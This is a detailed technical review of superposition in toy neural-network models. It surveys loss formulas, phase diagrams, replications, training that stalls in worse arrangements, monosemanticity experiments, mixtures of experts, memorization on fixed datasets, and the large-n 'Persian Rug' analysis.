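When active values follow any other distribution, *Emergent phases of superposition* replaces 1/3 with the average squared value and 1/4 with the square of the average value. Doubling every value of a feature therefore quadruples the loss from dropping it.

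Dropping a rare feature adds about I_i p_i/3 to the loss, so halving its density reduces the added loss almost as much as halving its importance. The bias matters more for common features because it can replace a dropped feature with its average, which is a better approximation when the feature is nearly always active. The added loss therefore peaks at p_i = 2/3 and then falls. Dropping a feature that is always active adds the same loss as dropping an equally important one that is active in a third of inputs.

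Without superposition, the best the network can do is store the m features with the highest dropping costs. Whether it should also store another depends on the cost of sharing. For an antipodal pair of features i and j, the sharing loss from the two-feature network becomes

p_i p_j (I_i + I_j)/6

Dropping a rare feature therefore adds little to the loss, and so does making it share a dimension with another feature. Dropping a feature of low importance also adds little, but low importance doesn't reduce the loss from sharing in the same way, because the errors the feature causes in the other feature's output are weighted by the other feature's importance.

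Suppose the partner feature has importance 1 and density 0.2, and the network can either pair a second feature with it or drop the second feature. The table compares two choices of second feature, one rare but important and the other common but unimportant.

| Candidate feature | Cost of dropping it | Cost of pairing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance 1, density 0.02 | 0.0066 | 0.0013 | Pair it |
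| Importance 0.1, density 0.2 | 0.0057 | 0.0073 | Drop it |

Dropping either of the two features increases the loss by nearly the same amount, but only the rare one is worth storing. For a given feature i, pairing adds the least loss when the partner j has the lowest p_j(I_i + I_j), which means j is rare or unimportant.

*Emergent phases of superposition* extends the two-feature comparison to a network that stores m equally important features at right angles. When all features are rare, adding another feature in the direction opposite a stored one always lowers the loss.

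With more than 2m stored features, some overlaps are positive and cause errors even when only one feature is active. The extra loss from storing feature i then depends mostly on how often the other features are active, whereas the benefit still shrinks as p_i falls. A sufficiently rare feature therefore isn't worth storing. This explains why the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues collapsed once one of its features became rare enough. Much larger networks with unequal feature frequencies also store the rarest features last.

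### Where the two phase diagrams agree and differ

Scherlis and colleagues drew a phase diagram for six features in three dimensions, in which five features have coefficient 1 and the sixth has coefficient v. The boundaries follow from the capacity rule, and the table lists the boundaries for active values spread evenly around zero.

| Density p | Kurtosis k | Sixth feature gets no capacity if v is below | Sixth feature gets a whole dimension if v is above |
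|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

This resembles the diagrams of Elhage and colleagues. A much less important feature gets no capacity, a much more important one gets its own dimension, and the region between them, where features share dimensions, grows as features become rarer. When features are dense, that region vanishes and a feature switches directly from no capacity to a whole dimension. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general shape when they trained their model with ReLU neurons and with GeLU neurons, which apply a smoothed version of the ReLU. This is fairly good evidence that the basic pattern does not depend on squaring.

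In the quadratic model, the capacity of a sharing feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important. At k = 9, for example, a sixth feature with v = 1.2 has a capacity of 0.63, and the other five have 0.47 each. In the ReLU model, the capacity instead stays close to 1/2 over a large region, which presumably corresponds to antipodal pairs.

Scherlis and colleagues attribute this to how features divide into groups. They proved that efficient arrangements have the perpendicular blocks that Ivanov and colleagues later derived from the frame operator. Within each block, the squared length of a direction is proportional to its capacity. The quadratic model puts all features that share dimensions into one large block, where capacity can be divided in any proportion. The lengths that minimize its loss already satisfy this proportionality, so the block does not increase the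 loss.

In the ReLU model, a large block with unequal capacities would distort the outputs. If two features in the same block had capacities of 0.9 and 0.3, the squared length of the second would be a third of the first's, and the network could not reproduce both at the right size without very different biases. Small blocks let each group have its own scale, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, so an antipodal pair of equally long directions can only give each feature a capacity of 1/2.

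The models also differ on very important features. In the quadratic model, a sixth feature with v above 2.5 always gets its own dimension, however rare the features are. That threshold corresponds to an importance of about 6 in the ReLU model, because the loss from dropping a feature grows with v² in the quadratic model and with I in the ReLU model. In the ReLU model with six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that features orders of magnitude more important than any other still shared dimensions.

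The loss formulas help explain why. Three antipodal pairs fit six features into three dimensions, so giving one feature its own dimension forces the other five into a plane. At p = 0.01, arranging those five in a pentagon gives a loss of about 0.0008. Pairing the important feature with another gives a loss of only p²(1 + I)/6, which reaches 0.0008 when I is nearly 50. With six features in five dimensions, the other five can fit into four dimensions with a single pair. Giving the important feature its own dimension therefore adds no loss, and Scherlis and colleagues found that the very important feature no longer shares a dimension.

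The block structure also affects how easily researchers can interpret a network. If features form antipodal pairs, rotating the hidden space can align each pair with one neuron, so each neuron responds to only two features. In a single large block, many features project onto many neurons however the space is rotated.

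## 2022 to 2026: replications, and whether training finds the best solution

Elhage and colleagues showed early results to researchers at other organisations and published their comments with the paper. Several of the commenters had repeated the experiments with their own code, which they wrote from the description in an early draft. A programming error in the original code is therefore very unlikely to explain the results they matched, although everyone used the same kind of model, data and loss.

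| Researchers | What they matched |
|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | Trained networks at different densities, both phase diagrams, and the plot of dimensions per feature for uniform features |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | Trained networks at different densities and both phase diagrams |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Trained networks at different densities, the dimensionality of single features, and sudden jumps during training |
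| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some of the graphs of trained networks, plus plots from very small models that fit the results on dimensionality and training |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | Trained networks at different densities and all the experiments with a ReLU in the hidden layer |

Wu and Mossing found the results surprisingly easy to reproduce. Hobbhahn got identical results and also reproduced most of the follow-up paper by Henighan and colleagues. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer repeated several results before building networks that avoid sharing, though Schiefer is also an author of the original paper. None of the commenters reports repeating the experiments with correlated features, so there is less evidence for those findings.

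The replications show that different groups get the same networks from the same training recipe, but not that those networks have the lowest possible loss. The phase diagrams and the capacity rule describe the lowest-loss networks. If training tends to get stuck at a higher loss, every group that follows the recipe may get stuck in the same way. McGrath's exact solution for two features showed that training could get stuck, because the loss has two separate minima at some combinations of density and importance. He saw no reason why larger networks should be different.

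### Keeping the best of many runs

Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum of a linear autoencoder is a global minimum, so training cannot settle in a worse one. Elhage and colleagues found that training the ReLU network could settle in a worse local minimum when they made one feature of the pentagon rarer or more common. Gradient descent had great difficulty with two hidden dimensions, far more than with three. To get clean results, they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

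Many of the rejected networks had settled into the geometry that was worse at that density, so a scatter plot of all the losses showed one curve for the pentagon and another for the two antipodal pairs. The researchers could then see where the curves cross.

They also trained 1,000 networks at every density with ten features and five hidden neurons, each neuron with its own ReLU, and displayed only the best. The typical network was often similar, but the best ones showed more clearly how features line up with neurons. The number of runs matters a great deal when good solutions are rare. If one run in a hundred finds the best arrangement, ten runs have about a 10% chance of including it, while 1,000 runs will almost certainly include it.

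Choosing the best of 1,000 runs is a sound way to find the arrangement with the lowest loss. It is weaker evidence of what a single training run will produce, and researchers usually train a large network only once.

Elhage and colleagues also followed networks during training. In one network with many uniform features, all of which ended up in antipodal pairs, they plotted each feature's dimensionality over time. Some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. McGrath suggested that the jumps happen when a network moves from one minimum to another.

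In another experiment, a network represented six features, in two correlated sets of three, in three dimensions. It first learned an arrangement like the one PCA gives, which then went through a series of simple geometric changes, each visible in the loss curve. The final arrangement was an octahedron, with features from different sets in antipodal pairs. Runs often ended in this arrangement but did not all take the same route to it.

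The shapes become cleaner with longer training and more competing features, so some of the untidiness in the published plots may come from networks whose features were still rearranging when training stopped. Elhage and colleagues investigated this only briefly and said that more work was needed.

### Six features in a plane

Chen and colleagues studied the stages of training in a case where they could calculate the loss exactly. Every input has exactly one active feature, with a value x between 0 and 1. Suppose that feature i is active and feature j is absent, and write a for the overlap W_i · W_j. Output j is then ReLU(ax + b_j). If a is positive and b_j lies between −a and 0, the output stays at zero until x reaches −b_j/a, and its average squared error is

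(a + b_j)³ / (3a)

In the best pentagon, each neighbour adds 0.0022 to the error. Similar formulas cover the other cases, and their sum gives the loss for any weights and biases without training a model.

With this formula, Chen and colleagues looked for critical points, which are settings of the weights and biases where the gradient is zero. Training slows down near a critical point and may stop there, whether or not it is the best solution. The regular polygons with four to eight corners described earlier are all critical points. For six features in a plane, the researchers catalogued 18 families of them, which differ in three ways:

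- The polygon has four, five or six corners.
- A dropped feature has either a bias of 1/12, its average value in these data, or a negative bias that keeps its output at zero.
- In a square, one or more corners can have such a negative bias that their outputs are always zero. The network gives these features a direction but never reports them.

The table compares four of these arrangements.

| Arrangement of six features | Loss | Learning coefficient |
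|---|---|---|
| Square, one dropped feature at its average and the other at zero | 0.104 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon, sixth output at zero | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth output at its average | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights and biases must be set to keep the loss unchanged. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change alters the loss. This network has 12 weights and six biases, 18 parameters in total. In the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions alter it and the coefficient is 8.5. In the pentagon with its sixth output at zero, the dropped feature's two weights and bias can also change slightly without altering the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so the coefficient is 7.

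This counting does not work for the squares, so Chen and colleagues estimated their coefficients numerically. For the squares with the most freedom, the estimates were sometimes negative, although the true coefficients cannot be. Chen and colleagues still consider the ranking correct.

The coefficient matters most clearly in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights after N training examples. An arrangement is more probable if it has a lower value of

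N × loss + coefficient × log N + constant

where the constant mainly reflects which weights were considered likely beforehand. With few examples, arrangements with a low coefficient are favoured even if they fit worse. With many examples, the loss decides. For the pentagon with its sixth output at zero and the hexagon, the two totals are equal when N is about 601. Chen and colleagues then drew random samples of weights according to these probabilities, using ten datasets of each size, and the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

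Gradient descent followed this pattern only partly. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues started networks close to the square arrangement and trained them for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples. In another, they started 400 networks from random samples of the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples. The loss repeatedly plateaued at values matching the calculated losses of the known arrangements.

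In a typical run, the network began with a square in which one corner's output was always zero, then moved to a square with four working corners, and then to a pentagon. The loss fell from about 0.153 to 0.104 to 0.069. At every observed jump the loss went down and the estimated learning coefficient went up, so training moved from simple arrangements that fit badly to more exactly specified ones that fit better.

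None of the observed jumps led from a pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon has the lower loss and 1,000 examples are enough to give it the higher Bayesian probability. A network that stays at a pentagon has a loss 28% or 43% above the hexagon's, depending on the sixth bias. The appendix shows seven runs with jumps, taken from 30 random seeds. Three of them ended at a pentagon and four at a square, which has more than twice the hexagon's loss.

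The ReLU is one reason a network gets stuck. If the sixth feature has a short direction and a clearly negative bias, its output is zero for every input. Small changes to its weights and bias then make no difference, so their gradient is exactly zero and training does not push the network to store the feature. Chen and colleagues allow that the jump to a hexagon may occur with a low probability at each step.

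They propose that every jump in training has a matching switch in the Bayesian probabilities as N grows. Their calculations support this for most of the jumps they saw and are inconclusive for two. Some switches in the Bayesian probabilities have no matching jump in training, and the hexagon is an example.

These experiments are strong evidence that the ReLU model can stop at a worse arrangement, because the loss of each arrangement is known exactly. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers reused a small dataset and started many runs near a square to see the high-loss stages. Learning in steps may also be less visible in other models. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a student network without superposition learned features in order of importance, but one with superposition learned them in parallel.

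### Superposition that disappeared with more training

A network can also look wrong because training ended too early. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the ReLU output model with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features. Bal trained three networks from different random starts for each combination of feature count (20, 40, 80 or 160) and sparsity S (from 0 to 0.99).

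The networks with 20 features served as a control. Twenty features fit into 20 dimensions at right angles with no error, so they have no reason to share dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at S = 0.95, and about 82% at S = 0.99. When Bal retrained these networks for 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero, so the apparent superposition came from the short training.

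Bal explains that a rare feature appears in few batches, so the network seldom receives information about it. Separating an antipodal pair of rare features is probably even slower than learning a dropped one, because the pair causes errors with probability p² and the dropped feature with probability p.

At p = 0.01, a batch of 1,024 inputs contains a given feature about ten times, but contains both members of a given pair only about once in ten batches. Over 1,500 steps, training would include roughly 150 inputs that push the network to separate the two, and over 8,000 steps about 800. Optimisers such as AdamW can compensate for small gradients but not for a lack of examples.

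It may be hard to tell from the loss curve that training has missed the best solution. If all 20 features formed antipodal pairs at p = 0.01, the total loss would be about 0.0003, which is 99.5% lower than the 0.066 of a network that stores nothing, even though every feature would be in the wrong arrangement.

Bal also recommends checking the length of each feature direction alongside its dimensionality, because dimensionality alone can mislead. The advice is sound, but part of the problem comes from his formula:

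‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues rescale W_i to length one in the denominator, but Bal's formula does not. When W_i is close to zero, the original definition gives almost zero, while Bal's can give 1. Bal's formula also gives 1 for every feature when a network keeps an m-dimensional subspace of the inputs, as the best networks do when the features are equal and always active.

This affects his results for networks with more features than dimensions. He reports that every feature had its own dimension at S = 0, even with 160 features in 20 dimensions, which is impossible. His table is better evidence of when networks stop behaving like linear ones than of when features stop having their own dimensions. The control is less affected, since a loss of about zero with 20 features in 20 dimensions is possible only if the features are all perpendicular. The exact figures of 8% and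 82% still depend on the formula.

The formula also matters for a regime that Bal calls diffuse sharing. With 160 features at S = 0.99, he found a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature, below the 0.1 threshold he uses to flag a feature as possibly dropped. The average squared length was 1.40, so the network had stored them all. Multiplying the dimensionality by the average squared length gives about 0.11, the dimensionality by the original definition. That is close to the 0.125 each feature would have if 160 features shared 20 dimensions equally, and also to what random directions would give. Bal leaves open whether this is a distinct phase. Longer training would help test this, because some of these networks might still form smaller groups.

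### What to check in a replication

The control with n = m takes the least compute of any check, and it works at any density. If its loss does not approach zero, the network needs more training steps before its results with n > m are reliable. Smaller values of p need more steps, and training should continue until it no longer changes the loss or the arrangement.

*Emergent phases of superposition* includes similar checks for much larger networks. In an example with 10,000 features and 200 hidden dimensions, the loss levelled off before step 30,000, and training for 50,000 steps did not change the results. For several settings, ten random starts gave losses and numbers of stored features too similar to tell apart in the plots. Most of the other results therefore come from a single run, although the variation may be larger close to a phase change.

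Agreement between runs is good evidence that a result is reproducible, but all the runs may have missed a better arrangement. A flat loss curve doesn't rule this out either, because the networks of Chen and colleagues had flat loss curves while in a pentagon arrangement. Comparing the trained network's loss with an exact loss, where one is available, is a much stronger test. For six equally important features in a plane, with one active per input, the hexagon's loss is 0.048. A run that levels off at 0.062 or 0.069 has stopped at a pentagon and needs a different random start.

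## 2022 to 2026: what changes when the activation, the layers or the data change

Replications of the basic model kept the ReLU on the output, the hidden layer without an activation function and the unlimited supply of new inputs. Other experiments changed one of these at a time. Superposition of rare features persists under most of these changes, but antipodal pairs and sharp boundaries often do not.

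### Another function on the output

Antipodal pairs depend on how the output function treats negative numbers. In the earlier example, only one feature of a pair is active, with value 0.8. The readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, but the correct outputs are 0.8 and 0.

| Output function | Output for the active feature | Output for the absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.80 | 0 |
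| GeLU | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| Square | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When two features point in opposite directions, GeLU lets through a small negative signal for the inactive feature and shrinks the signal for the active one. Squaring gives both features the same output, so without a bias the output doesn't show which one is active. But squaring also shrinks an overlap of 0.31 to 0.10, so it probably suits arrangements with many small overlaps better than opposite pairs.

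In a comment published with the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different depending on the activation function, which suggested to him that some functions induce more polysemanticity than others. The full study by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues compared squaring, ReLU and GeLU in two models, the 2022 model and the team's own regression model. The regression model's diagrams, however, had the same general shape with all three functions. Some aspects of the diagrams still varied, and the team did not separate the effect of the function from that of the model.

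One likely reason for the difference is that changing the activation function in the regression model also changes the task. A network of ReLU neurons learns to predict a sum of ReLUs, and a network of squaring neurons learns to predict a sum of squares, so the function always suits the target. In the 2022 model, the target is x_i whichever activation function is used, and some functions reproduce it much better than others.

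The loss matters as much as the output function. If one feature is active at a time and the loss counts only the error on that feature, a linear network can store any number of features with zero loss, as long as every direction has length one. It could even give all the features the same direction. Every other output would then show a false signal, so the outputs would be useless to anyone who did not already know which feature was active. The basic model needs the ReLU for superposition because its loss also penalizes errors on absent features.

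### A ReLU in the hidden layer

The hidden dimensions of the basic model are not neurons, because rotating the hidden space changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second model with a ReLU in the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each hidden ReLU acts on a single dimension, so rotating the hidden space now changes the output. Researchers can read W directly because each row lists how strongly one neuron responds to each feature.

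A ReLU on the hidden layer rules out the simplest arrangement in the basic model, in which two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1. When only the second feature is active, the neuron's input is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the information about that feature is lost.

The researchers used n = 10, m = 5 and importances of 0.75^i, and showed the best of 1,000 networks at each density. When features are common, each neuron represents a single feature. As features become rarer, some neurons become polysemantic, first with a few features each and then with more. Single-feature and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same network. The researchers thought the change looked much like a phase change at the level of neurons, although they could not say exactly how to define one. Over some ranges of density, the best network always had the same weight configuration.

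In the polysemantic networks, a feature typically corresponds to a set of neurons. For example, five neurons form ten pairs, so each of ten features can have its own pair. Suppose each feature has a weight of 0.71 on its two neurons and −0.71 on the other three, and the biases are zero. When one feature is active, its two neurons fire and the other three stay at zero. The feature's own output is then exactly right, and every other output is zero or negative before the final ReLU. The network therefore reproduces all ten features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

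The arrangement fails badly when two features are active. If their pairs share no neurons and the values are equal, all five neurons are zero and the network loses both features. If their pairs share a neuron, only that neuron fires, and the network outputs four active features instead of two. The arrangement can be worthwhile only when features are very rare.

A serious weakness of the model, as its designers point out, is that reproducing the input does not require a hidden ReLU, and the network bypasses it whenever possible. With a large positive bias c on each hidden neuron, Wx + c never falls below zero, so the ReLU has no effect. The output bias can then subtract the constant that c adds, which turns the network back into the basic model. Even without hidden biases, a network with enough features can approximate them by averaging over those features. This is one reason the experiment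 used only ten features, and it limits how much the results can show about larger layers.

### Computing while in superposition

A task that needs the hidden ReLU removes this weakness. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature, with active values now spread evenly between −1 and 1. These networks use separate matrices for encoding and decoding:

h = ReLU(W_1x)

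y′ = ReLU(W_2h + b)

Here W_1 and W_2 are whole matrices, not the directions of features 1 and 2. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

The main experiment had n = 100 features, m = 40 neurons and importances of 0.8^i. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When they were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. This suggests that superposition can support computation as well as storage, at least for a simple function applied to each feature separately. However, superposition could lower the loss only slightly in this setup. Giving two neurons to each of the 20 most important features would already cover almost 99% of the total importance, so sharing neurons could remove at most about 1%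 of the loss that a network storing nothing would have.

At intermediate densities, many neurons represented one feature and a minority were highly polysemantic. The neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature. Many others had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations would have mixed causes. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, but the resemblance was described as only suggestive.

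They also worked out how one of the networks limits interference. Suppose that a neuron receives feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and passes its activation on to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. It then handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2:

| Active feature | Neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, at 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
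| Feature 2, at −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

With weights of 1 and −1, each feature would cause a false signal of 1 in the other's output. The unequal weights nearly remove one false signal and make the other four times as large. A second neuron corrects the larger one by pushing output 2 below zero whenever feature 1 would disturb it, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero. The correction does little harm unless both features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues call the unequal weighting asymmetric superposition.

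### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

All of these networks except the one with three features and six neurons have more features than neurons, so they can represent every feature only if some neurons are polysemantic. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave the network more neurons than features to see whether the polysemantic neurons would disappear.

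Their data had 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so a typical input had eight active features. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 numbers into 64, and a network with a layer of up to 1,024 ReLU neurons was trained to recover all 512 features from only those 64 numbers. The input was therefore in superposition by design, and training determined only how the neurons recovered the features from it. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic, or responding to one feature, if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the neuron's summed responses to all features presented singly.

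Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 features each had one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. Networks trained at low rates had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most of the features. One therefore cannot tell from the loss whether a network's neurons are polysemantic. The researchers were weakly inclined to think that the solutions lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, since networks hardly moved between them after the loss levelled off.

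Because the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, the researchers tried lowering every starting bias by 1 to steer training. Typical inputs to a neuron were only about 1/8 in size, so at first no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. A small weight decay on the biases slowly raised them until neurons began to fire and ordinary training took over. The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested and had slightly lower loss.

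The result also held when feature frequencies followed a power law, and with GeLU neurons after a change in the training procedure. It held up to a density of about 1/8, where a typical input has 64 active features, equal to the number of dimensions in the compressed input. Even the purest networks had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons. For the absolute-value task, purer networks had a lower loss, but negative initial biases produced them only when combined with a high learning rate or less weight decay.

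Polysemantic neurons can therefore result from the path that training takes, even when the network has room to avoid them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a 2026 paper on language models, credits Lecomte and co-workers with a similar conclusion, that polysemanticity can arise without any pressure on capacity. This is plausible because features can share neurons by chance. If training assigned each of 512 features to one of 1,024 neurons at random, about 128 pairs of features would share a neuron. The same paper adds that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs that activate it share a word form. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks space.

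The remedy that Jermyn and colleagues found requires more computation, because a wider layer needs more multiplications. A simple attempt to avoid some of them by making the network sparse raised the loss considerably. With a fixed number of neurons, removing superposition raises the loss instead. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy models by penalizing the total hidden activation, but the network then dropped the less important features.

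### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts divides a layer into blocks of neurons called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each input. Most neurons are switched off for any given input, which reduces the computation that extra neurons require. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such networks would show less superposition. A dense network runs every neuron on every input, including neurons that are mostly inactive, and superposition puts those neurons to use. A mixture of experts avoids much of this wasted computation by not running them.

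Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by making each expert a small ReLU output model with its own matrix and biases. The router scores the experts for each input, and the output is a weighted sum of the results from the k best-scoring experts. The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total:

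| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. The mixtures tended to store only about as many features as they had dimensions. This supports the prediction, but the measure adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions, which increase when a network uses negative biases. Longer directions may therefore account for part of the difference between the dense network and the mixtures.

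The experts were purer, but the dense network had a lower loss at every density. The gap narrowed as experts were added, but the result still fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that mixtures of experts may become more interpretable without losing performance.

Chaudhari and colleagues then redrew the phase diagrams for two features in one dimension, three features in one dimension and three features in two dimensions, with one active expert per input. They trained ten networks for each combination of importance and density and kept the best. The dense networks reproduced the sharp boundaries found in 2022. With two or more experts, the transitions became more gradual. One expert usually specialized in the most important feature. At densities between about 0.3 and 0.5, some diagrams showed a patchy mixture of dropped, shared and separate features, which the researchers attribute to solutions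 with similar losses.

Extra dimensions probably explain part of this change. In these diagrams, each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense network, so a mixture of two experts had twice as many in total. Two experts with one dimension each can represent two features without dropping either or making them share a dimension.

Routing also changes which combinations of features each expert has to represent. In one network with two features and three experts, the router sent inputs with only feature 1 active to one expert, inputs with only feature 2 active to another, and inputs with both active to the third. The first two experts therefore had no interference between features. This network's loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for one that sent every input to a single expert. The patchy regions may also reflect unstable training, which the researchers report for mixtures of experts.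 Ten runs per point may not be enough to find the best solution reliably.

### A fixed set of training examples

These experiments all used new random inputs throughout training. Henighan and colleagues instead trained the ReLU output model on a fixed set of N examples, each rescaled to length one, with n = 10,000 equally important features, p = 0.001 and m = 2. An example has about ten active features, and two examples rarely share any, so the examples in a small set are almost perpendicular to one another.

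With few examples, the columns of W are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the examples form a regular polygon with N corners. The network has stored whole examples instead of the features it would normally store. The researchers applied the dimensionality formula to these hidden vectors and got 2/N for each, as expected for a regular polygon in a plane.

The polygon of examples can have more corners than a polygon of features because an example always appears at the same strength. A feature's value varies between 0 and 1, so a strongly negative bias makes the output zero for its smaller values. An example always has strength 1, so the vector length and bias can be set to make its own output exactly 1 and its neighbours' outputs 0. With eight corners, this takes a length of 1.85 and a bias of −2.41. The same calculation works for any number of corners, but the required length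 grows with that number, and Henighan and colleagues note that unlimited storage would need unlimited numerical precision.

With thousands of examples, the network stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between the two regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell, which is known as double descent. This also occurred in networks with more hidden dimensions, which were easier to train. At m = 4, longer training raised the peak in error, and very strong weight decay removed it.

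The sequence is ordered by dataset size, not by stages of a single training run. Some networks in the middle regime went in the opposite direction during training, briefly learning features and then losing them by the end.

Two researchers repeated the work. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features, each ten times as frequent, as well as with other loss functions and with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks began to store features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the error at the bump reached 5,000 instead of about 1.01. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. The three regimes are therefore well supported, but the position and height of the bump remain uncertain.

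Jermyn also tested two explanations for when networks switch from storing examples to storing features. The first was that weight decay causes the switch by limiting the size of the weights. Stronger decay should then move the switch to smaller datasets, but it had no visible effect. The second was that each feature must appear in the training data several times in different combinations. The switch should then depend on Np, the expected number of appearances per feature, and networks with very different densities did switch at about the same value, roughly ten. The match was less close with more hidden dimensions, so Jermyn did not consider the explanation complete.

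Repeating an example can bring back memorization even in a large dataset. In a set of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times was represented in the plane alongside four features, displacing the fifth. With N examples and n features, each active with probability p, learning a feature helps on about Np examples, while memorizing an example that appears R times helps with about np features on each appearance. Jermyn therefore estimated that memorizing is worthwhile when R exceeds roughly N/n, whatever the density. His results were noisy but followed a line at 0.4N/n for larger datasets. For smaller ones, the network needed more repetitions than the estimate predicts.

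## 2024: solving the model when there are thousands of features

Chen and colleagues could calculate exact losses because their networks had only two hidden dimensions and a few features. With thousands of features, nobody can list the possible arrangements. In *The Persian Rug*, Aditya Cowsik, Kfir Dolev and Alex Infanger found that the problem becomes simpler again when the number of features, n, is very large. If the features are uniform, three numbers are enough to predict the loss, and the individual weights no longer matter.

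Their network has separate matrices for encoding and decoding:

h = W_in x

x′ = ReLU(W_out h + b)

The output depends on the two matrices only through their product, the n by n matrix G = W_out W_in. Its entry G_ij gives the effect of feature j on output i. In the 2022 model, G is WᵀW. Because everything passes through m dimensions, G has rank at most m. The data are the same as before, with every feature equally important. Cowsik and colleagues trained each network on batches of 1,024 new inputs until the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100.

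### What the trained weights look like

One of the paper's networks has 512 features at p = 4.5%, so about 23 features are active in a typical input. The diagonal entries of G are all close to 1.29 and the biases are all close to −0.18, with standard deviations of about 0.01. The off-diagonal entries of G are much smaller and scatter around zero like noise.

This network treats all its features almost identically. Without interference, it would return an active feature of value x as 1.29x − 0.18. Values below 0.14 become zero, 0.62 stays the same, and 1 becomes 1.11. As in the pentagon, a large diagonal entry compensates for the negative bias.

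The uniformity increases with n. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks at many combinations of p and m/n and measured how much the diagonal entries, the biases and the total interference varied within each network. With 128 features, the diagonal entries still varied considerably, mainly when both p and m/n were small. With 8,192 features, every output received nearly the same amount of interference.

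### From millions of weights to three numbers

Before the ReLU, output i is G_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j + b_i. Replacing the diagonal entries with a common value a and the biases with a common value b gives

x′_i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b), where ν_i = (1/a) Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j

The term ν_i is the total interference in output i, measured on the same scale as the feature. It is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so if no small group of them dominates, it is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem and is described by its mean and standard deviation. The bias can absorb the mean, which leaves only the standard deviation σ. A network with 8,192 features and 2,048 hidden dimensions has about 34 million weights and biases, but its loss depends only on a, b and σ.

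The input completely determines the interference, so it isn't random. But output i receives only the sum x_i + ν_i, which isn't enough to separate the two parts, so the interference acts like noise.

To check whether a few terms dominate, Cowsik and colleagues calculated

Σ_{j≠i} |G_ij|³ / (Σ_{j≠i} G_ij²)^(3/2)

for every output and recorded the largest value. The ratio is 1 for a feature in an antipodal pair, because all its interference comes from one partner, and about 0.61 in a regular pentagon. If N features interfere equally, it is 1/√N. In the trained networks it fell towards zero as n grew.

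That is good evidence about the weights, but the ratio doesn't account for how rarely each x_j is active. The interference is close to Gaussian only if many features are active at once, so np must also be large. With n = 8,192 and p = 0.001, only about eight features are active in a typical input, so their combined interference is still not Gaussian.

### Setting the bias

All features behave alike, so the loss can be calculated for one feature by separating the inputs in which it is absent from those in which it is active:

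L = (1 − p)L_off + pL_on

L_off = average of ReLU(aν + b)²

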